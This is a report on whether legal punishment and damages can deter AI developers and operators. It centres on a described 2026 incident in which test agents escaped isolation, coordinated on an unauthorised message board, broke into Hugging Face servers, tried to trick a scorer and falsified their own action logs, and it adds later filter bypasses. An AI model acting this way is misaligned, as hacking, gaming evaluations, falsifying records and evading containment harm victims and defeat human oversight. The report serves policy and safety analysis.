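# Accountability for harm caused by AI systems: can punishment deter developers and operators?

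## When an AI system does what would be a crime for a person

Accountability for harm caused by AI systems concerns who must answer, and how, when an AI system injures someone. When a machine causes harm, courts have long looked for the person behind it, such as the driver, the factory owner, or the engineer who skipped an inspection. That person is harder to find when the harm comes from an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. An agent may take thousands of actions before anybody looks. Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether existing law can hold the people and companies behind such agents responsible, and whether the threat of punishment or damages would make them more careful.

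In this report, the developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an AI system to work and can supervise it. If a bank buys an agent to sort its invoices, the bank is the operator and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. A developer testing its own model is also its operator, as OpenAI was in the best-known incident so far.

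### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some safeguards turned off to see the most they could do. OpenAI meant the test to run in isolation, but the agents reached the open internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

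OpenAI later gave records covering 7 to 13 July to two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

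Accounts of why the agents broke in have changed. OpenAI (2026) first said the models were searching Hugging Face's database for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score, and no human had asked them to break into another company to do so.

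The victim found out before the company that was running the agents. By OpenAI's own reconstruction, the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without yet knowing whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it said so publicly the next day. (How investigators connected the attack to OpenAI is a subject of its own.)

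Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not sue. When an interviewer asked its chief executive, Clément Delangue, whether he thought it was a crime, he did not answer directly, but said that the company had been obliged to report it and that engineers had built an autonomous system and made mistakes (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He also warned against a future in which companies that create such agents are not accountable for them. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a few days earlier he had publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence and for the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did. The two companies worked together on the repairs. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the liability researcher Slabe (2026) considers the decision not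 to sue rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider AI industry. That seems right, so the absence of a lawsuit is poor evidence that nothing wrongful happened.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations from test environments it had wrongly believed were sealed. Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and hacked another company. According to The Indian Express, Meta attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that runs security evaluations for it, so Meta was not solely responsible for supervising the test. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that Google made a comparable disclosure.

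In a complaint filed in November 2026, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, it is hard to treat the July attack as an isolated event.

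### The crime-accountability problem

If a person had broken into Hugging Face in this way, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have been the obvious place for US prosecutors to start. This forty-year-old federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors face two obstacles when agents do the same thing.

Software is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it, and it owns nothing that a court could take. That leaves the people involved and the company, but nobody at OpenAI carried out the break-in. The company maintains that it did not order one and has called the behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". In August it wrote that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Companies are legal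 persons and courts do convict them, but usually through an employee or manager who had a guilty state of mind. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that whatever an agent may intend would be hard to attribute to the company that made it.

The crime-accountability problem arises when an AI system does what would be a crime for a human, but no person or company meets the legal conditions for guilt. Slabe describes the July conduct as criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach.

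How well the July case fits the definition depends largely on whether OpenAI expected the attack. In the weeks before it, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. These points weaken the claim that OpenAI was surprised, but they don't disprove it. Ignoring signs that agents are escaping may well be careless, perhaps even reckless, but it is not the same as intending a break-in at a particular company. Whether criminal law covers such conduct remains unsettled. In November 2026, Arizona opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI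 companies over suspected intrusions at banks, but NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* mentions no charges.

The easy case is a person who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. If a thief tells an agent to empty somebody's bank account, the thief has the intent and the agent is a tool. A White House executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally. The director of the FBI, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the disclosed incidents appears to involve such a person, so a policy limited to these cases would not cover any of them.

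An AI agent may also do something that would be a crime for a person without its ordinary user intending it. A shopkeeper might tell an agent to raise her profits and learn only a month later that it broke into a competitor's server to copy the price list. If she had given the same vague instruction to a human assistant who did this, she might also have escaped a criminal charge, but the police could have arrested the assistant. When the work is delegated to an AI agent, there may be no one with a guilty mind, as there normally would be if a person had done it.

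Someone may still have to pay for the harm even if nobody is guilty of a crime, because the legal conditions for guilt are stricter than those for owing money. Much of the debate over AI accountability depends on that difference.

### Guilt, fault and damages

In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring prison or a fine. In a civil case, a claimant, usually the injured party, sues for money or a court order and generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The same event can lead to both. Public authorities can also bring civil cases, as California has against OpenAI. (OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.) "Sanction" here means any of the penalties that may result, whether prison,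 a fine, damages, a ban or a court order.

Most crimes require mens rea, Latin for a guilty mind, in the form of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. An engineer in charge of a test like the one in July intends an intrusion if she tells the agents to enter another company's servers. If she sees them doing it and lets the test continue, she acts knowingly. If she has read about earlier escapes and starts the next test in the same insecure environment, a prosecutor might call her reckless. If she never opened the reports of those escapes, she has probably been negligent at most, which is not enough for most serious crimes.

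Civil law is less demanding. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the claimant has to prove the failure. Liability depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Legal experts told The Indian Express that if break-ins by AI agents become more frequent, it could become easier to argue that they were foreseeable. A developer that claims in 2027 that it could not have foreseen a break-in will have to explain why it did not know of the risk from the incidents disclosed in 2026.

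Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Commentators on AI tend to explain how this differs from negligence by using dangerous animals as an analogy, though not always in the same way. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. He objects to the missing lock, which is a complaint of negligence. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose proposal Slabe summarises, would put developing the most advanced AI in the same legal class as keeping wild animals. Under that rule, the tiger's owner would pay for the harm it caused even if the cage had the best lock available.

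A claimant who wins on either basis normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. If an intrusion costs the victim $3 million in repairs and lost business, the award is $3 million. A court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant or to deter it and others.

### What accountability is for

People who demand accountability for AI may want different things. The simplest is compensation, which does not require a trial. Hugging Face may have recovered its losses from OpenAI privately, but Slabe notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

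Others want condemnation, a public judgment that somebody did wrong. Slabe argues for a new criminal offence largely for this reason. He argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction marks the conduct as wrongful and can support orders to withdraw a model or reform the company.

Condemnation is fair only if someone deserves it, and philosophers have doubted for two decades whether anyone does when an autonomous machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He argued that we hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that nobody could have predicted, which removes the usual ground for blame. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He found no fair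 way to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, and he concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

John Danaher argues in "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016) that people who suffer a wrong look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. When a robot did the damage, there may be no suitable culprit, even if a manufacturer pays for all of it. Danaher worried that the public would then turn on scapegoats. Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that covers much more than blame for a foreseen result and can extend to new technologies.

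The July case partly supports both sides. No individual at OpenAI appears to have chosen the attack, which is the situation Matthias had in mind. But people did choose the test, the reduced safeguards and the level of monitoring, and there is no obvious reason they could not be held accountable for those choices.

Deterrence, the separate aim at issue here, means using the prospect of a penalty to make people more careful. It does not depend on settling the dispute between Matthias and Tigard, because a company that must pay for every break-in has a reason to check its test environments whether or not anybody there deserves blame. A court could also convict one junior engineer and satisfy the public's wish for a culprit without changing how much the company spends on containment.

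It is hard to say whether legal sanctions would have made a difference in July. When OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, it also announced stricter controls and accepted that they would slow its research. No court had ruled against it by then. Publicity and concern for its customers may explain that response as well as fear of the law does, so the case for tougher sanctions depends on what they would add to those pressures.

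## How the threat of punishment changes behaviour, and what it needs to work

In September 2026 the US senator Josh Hawley called for a law that would make AI companies liable when their agents do damage because of reckless design. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he predicted that this would make companies "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models. Economists have a standard model that supports predictions of this kind and helps identify when they fail.

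### The expected sanction

The model comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than he would by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

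where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much a given sum matters to the person. For somebody who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to the gain minus p × f, the expected sanction. Suppose an offence brings in $50,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine. The expected sanction is $100,000, so the offence doesn't pay. If the chance of conviction falls to one in fifty, the expected sanction is only $20,000 and it does.

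The same expected sanction can deter some people more than others. A 50% chance of a $2 million fine and a 1% chance of a $100 million fine both come to $1 million on average. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the second more, while someone who likes risk will fear the first more. Becker noted that many judges believed offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his model, that belief is true only if offenders on balance like risk.

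Catching offenders costs the state money, but raising a fine costs it almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders cared only about the average punishment they could expect, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. This fails when offenders cannot pay, which is also a problem with AI companies. Becker did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate very quickly, but a company with a budget and a legal department probably fits his model better than a burglar does.

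### From crimes to accidents

A developer saves money by spending less on preventing accidents. Some of the harm from those accidents falls on people who neither made nor bought the product, so its price does not reflect that harm. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argues that making whoever caused the harm pay for it should lead them to balance risk against reward properly. A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes takes a precaution if the precaution costs less than the liability it avoids.

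Suppose a developer is about to run a test with a 10% chance of causing $200 million of harm to other companies. Better containment would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 5%. The average harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million, so spending $5 million would save society $10 million. If the developer always had to pay full damages, it would save the same $10 million, so it would buy the containment.

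Now suppose investigators trace only one such harm in four, and the victims of the other three get nothing. The precaution then saves the developer 5% × 25% × $200 million, or $2.5 million. The precaution costs twice that, so the developer skips it. Multiplying damages by four, to $800 million, restores the original incentive.

| What happens after a harm | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving to the developer | Worth $5 million? |
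|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer always pays full damages | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Developer pays in one case in four | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No |
| One case in four, damages multiplied by four | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Yes |

The general rule is to set total damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay. For example, if the harm is $200 million and the injurer has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the award should be $800 million, with $200 million as compensation and $600 million as punitive damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses this reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

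American courts do not set damages this way. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the law on punitive damages emphasises how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Weil adds that US law currently allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that was careless would therefore owe $200 million in the example, even if it had a three-in-four chance of never being found out.

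Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, objects that the multiplier is "almost never necessary". In most legal systems, worse conduct is more likely to lead to punishment, but the usual argument for the multiplier assumes that the chance of having to pay stays the same however the firm behaves. Suppose the developer in the example would have to pay half the time without the containment and a quarter of the time with it. Its expected liability would be $10 million without the containment and $2.5 million with it. That $7.5 million saving is enough to justify buying the containment at ordinary damages. Multiplying damages by four would raise the saving to $30 million, three times what the containment is worth to society, and might push the developer into wasteful caution.

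Some precautions with AI agents, such as keeping complete records of what an agent does, could also raise the probability that a developer has to pay for a harm, because they make it easier to prove who caused it. If a $5 million monitoring system halves the risk of an accident but doubles the chance that the developer has to pay when one happens, the developer's expected liability is $5 million whether or not it buys the system. Multiplying every award by four would not help, because the two figures would still be equal. Craswell's analysis implies that a court would have to adjust the multiplier to each defendant's chance of escaping liability, using four for a developer without the monitoring and two for a developer with it. He observes that few if any legal systems do this. US antitrust law, for example, triples damages for every defendant.

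These calculations all assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care should owe nothing, so containment saves it the full liability it would otherwise expect. If one harm in four is traced, the saving is $5 million and the developer breaks even. If one in three is traced, the saving is about $6.7 million, and containment is worth paying for without any multiplier. Craswell explains that a penalty for breaching a clear standard only has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile, and raising it further changes nothing. That holds only if courts apply the standard without mistakes. Nobody has yet settled what counts as adequate containment for an AI agent, so a developer would have to allow for the chance that a court will find it careless despite its precautions.

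### The conditions for deterrence

A multiplier makes up for the chance that the defendant escapes, but deterrence can fail for other reasons too. For the threat of a sanction to make a developer or operator more careful, all of the following must hold:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators trace it to an AI system and to the people or firms behind it.
3. The law makes at least one of them answer for it.
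4. The sanction reaches that person or firm, and outweighs what they gained by taking the risk.
5. They foresee the sanction and can do something to avoid it.
6. A defendant, a claimant and a court still exist afterwards.

The first three largely determine the probability in Becker's formula. If people notice 80% of harms, investigators trace 60% of those, and claimants win half of the cases that follow, the developer pays for 24% of harms. If investigators could trace only 5% of the harms that people notice, the developer would pay for only 2%. The multiplier would then be 50, and the award for a $200 million harm would be $10 billion. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the developer never pays, however large the multiplier.

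In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the intrusion on its own, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. A developer that expects to pay enormous damages has less reason to come forward, so raising penalties may lower the chance that developers have to pay them.

Competition affects the fourth condition. Suppose the $5 million containment also delays a product by two weeks, and customers spend $30 million with a rival in that time. Society loses little, because the customers still get a product, but the developer loses $30 million in sales. If even $10 million of that would have been profit, the precaution costs the developer $15 million in all, while avoiding full damages saves it only $10 million. Damages that match the harm may therefore be too low for competing firms. A rule that delayed every developer equally would remove much of the problem, since nobody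 could win customers by skipping the precaution. Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, but Hawley told the same hearing that he rejected any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together.

The fifth condition is partly about belief because, as Craswell notes, a firm responds to the probability of punishment it believes in, which may differ from the true one. The firm also needs some way of reducing the risk. Weil concedes that even the leading developers do not really know how to build safe systems. He still prefers to put the burden on them, because they have most of the expertise and the government would struggle to specify the right precautions. A developer that has no technical fix can also wait until it has better tools. That answers the worry that liability would require the impossible, although a developer in a race loses ground by waiting.

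The last condition fails in the worst catastrophes, where nobody would be left to sue or no court would be working.

### Evidence from crime and policing

Most research on deterrence concerns individuals, and much of it is hard to interpret because high crime can lead politicians to raise sentences, just as higher sentences may reduce crime. Prison also prevents offences by locking people up, whether or not it deters anyone. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that builds on his 2013 review of the field, the criminologist Nagin finds only five studies of imprisonment convincing.

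Three of the five studies found no deterrent effect from harsher punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with earlier convictions. Researchers compared the city's gun homicides with those in similar cities, and adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones, and found no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when defendants move to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached 18 put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

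A study of California's "three strikes" law, which can impose 25 years or more for a third serious offence, did find an effect. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. The fifth study, a randomised trial, found that a high chance of a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court-ordered fines.

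The evidence on policing is stronger. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling police patrols in high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He limits this conclusion to being caught, as research has not shown that making conviction or prison more certain after an arrest has the same effect. He also thinks police deter mainly by being present before a crime, since better investigations afterwards probably do little to raise the risk of arrest.

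These findings may apply only partly to AI developers. Unlike most of the people in these studies, a large AI company plans with lawyers and a budget, so it may well respond more to the size of a penalty. Nagin's results on sentences also come mostly from adding years to punishments that were already long. The trial on unpaid fines suggests that going from almost no punishment to a modest but certain one can matter a good deal. Developers whose agents break into other companies still face almost no punishment, so the first real penalty might change their behaviour more than later increases would.

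Nagin's explanation of why certainty matters fits large companies better. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of friends, whatever the court later decides. Likewise, a developer may lose customers as soon as the public learns that its AI agents attacked somebody. If so, raising the chance of discovery would deter developers even where the law on guilt remained unsettled. The closest equivalent to a police patrol would be an outside inspector who watches tests while they run.

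### Evidence from companies and hospitals

Research on corporate crime is closer to the subject, but its results are weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of offences such as price-fixing, pollution and breaches of workplace safety. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and some legal measures appeared to increase offending. The less rigorous studies reported stronger effects, which is a reason to distrust the more encouraging results. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, showed a consistent benefit only for individuals, and the results for firms were contradictory.

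Two years later, *What Works?*, by much the same team (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. This time, regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, though the result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend regular inspections together with some cooperation or education, and expect a mixture of interventions to work best. An evidence map by the research organisation 3ie gives the 2016 review a low confidence rating and the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues a high one, so the more cautious 2014 findings deserve more weight.

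Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. In Becker's terms, the expected sanction was small, so its effect should be small too. The reviews therefore don't show that companies ignore punishment, and they give little evidence of how a developer would respond to a likely and expensive sanction. They do suggest that passing a tough law without inspecting anybody would achieve little. The safety commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 would not fill that gap by themselves, because they are voluntary, according to MeriTalk.

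Medicine offers a more direct test of civil damages, because some US states have reduced how much injured patients can claim. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the economists Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 on non-economic damages, which cover losses such as pain and suffering. They compared changes in hospital safety there with changes in states that had no new cap (a difference-in-differences design). If the threat of damages makes hospitals careful, safety should get worse when that threat shrinks. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that the caps were generally associated with higher rates of preventable harm to patients. A report on Black's research by Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, adds that injuries rose but deaths did not.

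This is probably the best evidence here that the prospect of paying damages affects an organisation's care, but it is not conclusive. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Black and Zabinski, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledged that previous studies of malpractice had found weak and often null results. Outside hospitals, there is evidence that reducing liability may save lives. Rubin and Shepherd linked the states' reforms of liability law between 1981 and 2000 to an estimated 24,000 fewer deaths from accidents other than road crashes. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people bought more of them. Liability for AI could likewise reduce safety if the fear of lawsuits delayed a tool that protects hospitals from hackers.

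Hospitals also differ from AI developers in ways that make deterrence easier. They treat many patients and see the same kinds of injury repeatedly, so they can learn which precautions work and roughly what a mistake will cost. A handful of developers running new kinds of tests have much less experience to learn from. Developers may also gain far more from being first than a hospital gains from skipping a safety check. The hospital results support the claim that damages can change behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how large damages would have to be to deter an AI company.

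### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, the leading developers slowed some of their work before any court had punished them. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

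On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. Within days, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

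The September incident shows that a company can take expensive precautions and still lose control of an agent, but it is weak evidence of why the company took them. The law could have been a motive even without a court judgment, because an effective threat changes behaviour before anyone is punished. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

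Publicity and concern for customers may also have mattered, as they may have in July. Executives were also asking for government regulation, and a visible pause may have helped them appear responsible in Washington. MeriTalk reports that several had warned their technology could threaten humanity's existence. Some may have slowed down because they believed this.

The damages at stake in the incident probably do not explain the pause after 20 September, since a few messages to a chatbot would be unlikely to lead to a large award. But a company that carries on after a known escape is easier to accuse of recklessness, so its lawyers and safety staff might recommend the same pause for different reasons.

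Separating these motives would require comparing developers that faced similar publicity and politics but different liability, as Zabinski and Black compared states with and without new caps. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same public alarm and many of the same laws, and both slowed down within weeks of each other.

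## Tracing a harm to the AI system and to those behind it

When Hugging Face announced its July 2026 break-in, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to hold responsible. Attribution means establishing which AI system caused a harm and which people or firms are behind it. Somebody has to notice the harm and recognise that an AI agent caused it. Investigators then have to identify the model and the particular copy that acted, find the operator, and show whose decision led to the harm. A failure at almost any of these steps can let everyone responsible escape accountability.

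### From the damage to the decision

A company whose servers are under attack has a strong reason to look for the intruder. Other harms are easier to miss, such as when an agent copies a confidential price list without changing anything. Early signs may also be visible only to the operator. OpenAI researchers said that the models involved in the July attack had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

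The victim then has to tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that the puzzles websites use to screen out machines tend to be unreliable. Activity too fast for a person is a clue, but ordinary software is also fast, and an agent may write a program to do the work.

Even if the victim learns that the intruder was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, thousands of customers may be using that model at the same time. Chan and colleagues call each running copy an instance, with its own user, history, tools and memory. Knowing the model does little to identify which instance caused the harm. The agent's network address may help, but addresses change and several users can share one.

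Many agents also rely on other agents and on tools from several firms. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model, some cheap open-source agents and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, the remaining systems all report that they followed their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

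Most commercial models run on their developer's servers, so the developer can usually match an instance to a customer's account, but the account may show only a pseudonym. The login tokens that agents use on websites don't solve this, because each works for only one service. Chan and colleagues explain that such a token can't connect an agent's actions across services or show which agent created a sub-agent.

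Once investigators have found the operator, they still have to work out whose decisions mattered. METR describes several that contributed to the July attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. It also let agents that were supposed to work alone download software from a shared server, which they then used to exchange messages. The designers of the test, ExploitGym, estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Somebody had also left working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Ideally, investigators would rerun the test and change one thing at a time to learn which of these made the difference.

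### The inquiry by METR and Redwood

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and some 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

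The evidence from the first two visits would have been a poor basis for a lawsuit. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the agent that had written each one, but most of these agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, so it provided a much fuller set for the third visit.

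With those records, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. It also identified which agent found the exposed credentials and which one first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators can therefore tell apart more than a thousand copies of two models, at least when one company holds nearly all the records and hands them over.

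Even these records had gaps. OpenAI's transcripts did not show the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent checked a clock. In a test of this method, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. System resets had also erased parts of some transcripts. One agent found messages on the board that it had evidently written but had no record of sending.

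At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. All the examples METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed much.

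The three investigators could not have read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the agents lied but is not confident that it would have noticed. A defence lawyer could question evidence produced this way on several grounds.

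The inquiry established much more about what the agents did than about what people at OpenAI decided. Its terms excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how training had produced the behaviour. METR thought the disabled filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but assessing that was also outside its terms. METR had no access to the research prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated, so it could not have rerun the test with that model. OpenAI chose the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

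OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses why the safeguards failed, and the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. But OpenAI is a likely defendant in any legal case over the attack, and METR did not verify the report. Hugging Face could use its own server logs to trace what the intruders did there, but not to find out what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

### Openly released models

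The July case was easy in one respect, because only OpenAI could have been running the research prototype unless somebody had stolen it. Finding who ran a model is harder when the model is publicly available, and hardest when its developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anybody with a suitable computer can then download the model, alter it and run it without an account.

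| How the model is available | Who could be running it | Who has records of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Only inside the developer | The developer, unless somebody stole it or broke in | The developer |
| Through accounts on the developer's servers | Any customer | The developer and the customer |
| As published weights | Anybody with a suitable computer | Whoever ran it, and perhaps a firm that rented out the computer |

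When a model's weights are published, the developer may be easy to identify but know nothing about the incident, and the operator can delete the only complete records. Using open and closed models together can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In one variant of the story told by Arbel and colleagues, a criminal uses a commercial model to start fifteen copies of an open one. The copies then trick a stranger's agent into making the unlawful connection, so the clearest trail leads to the stranger.

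Investigators would have to fall back on ordinary cybercrime methods, such as tracing payments and rented servers. Those methods depend on the operator having paid somebody or made a mistake. A careful criminal with his own hardware may leave very little to find, and rules for AI developers will not change that.

### Number plates for agents

Cars carry number plates partly so that they can be traced after a fatal hit-and-run. Chan and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. In their "identity binding", somebody verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to an agent or to particular actions, such as a phone call the agent makes. Each instance of an agent would also carry a unique ID, protected by cryptography against forgery. If the agent splits a task among sub-agents, their IDs could point back to it. Many of these uses come from an earlier paper by Alan Chan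 and others, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024).

An ID could also display certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for something about the agent, such as the tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

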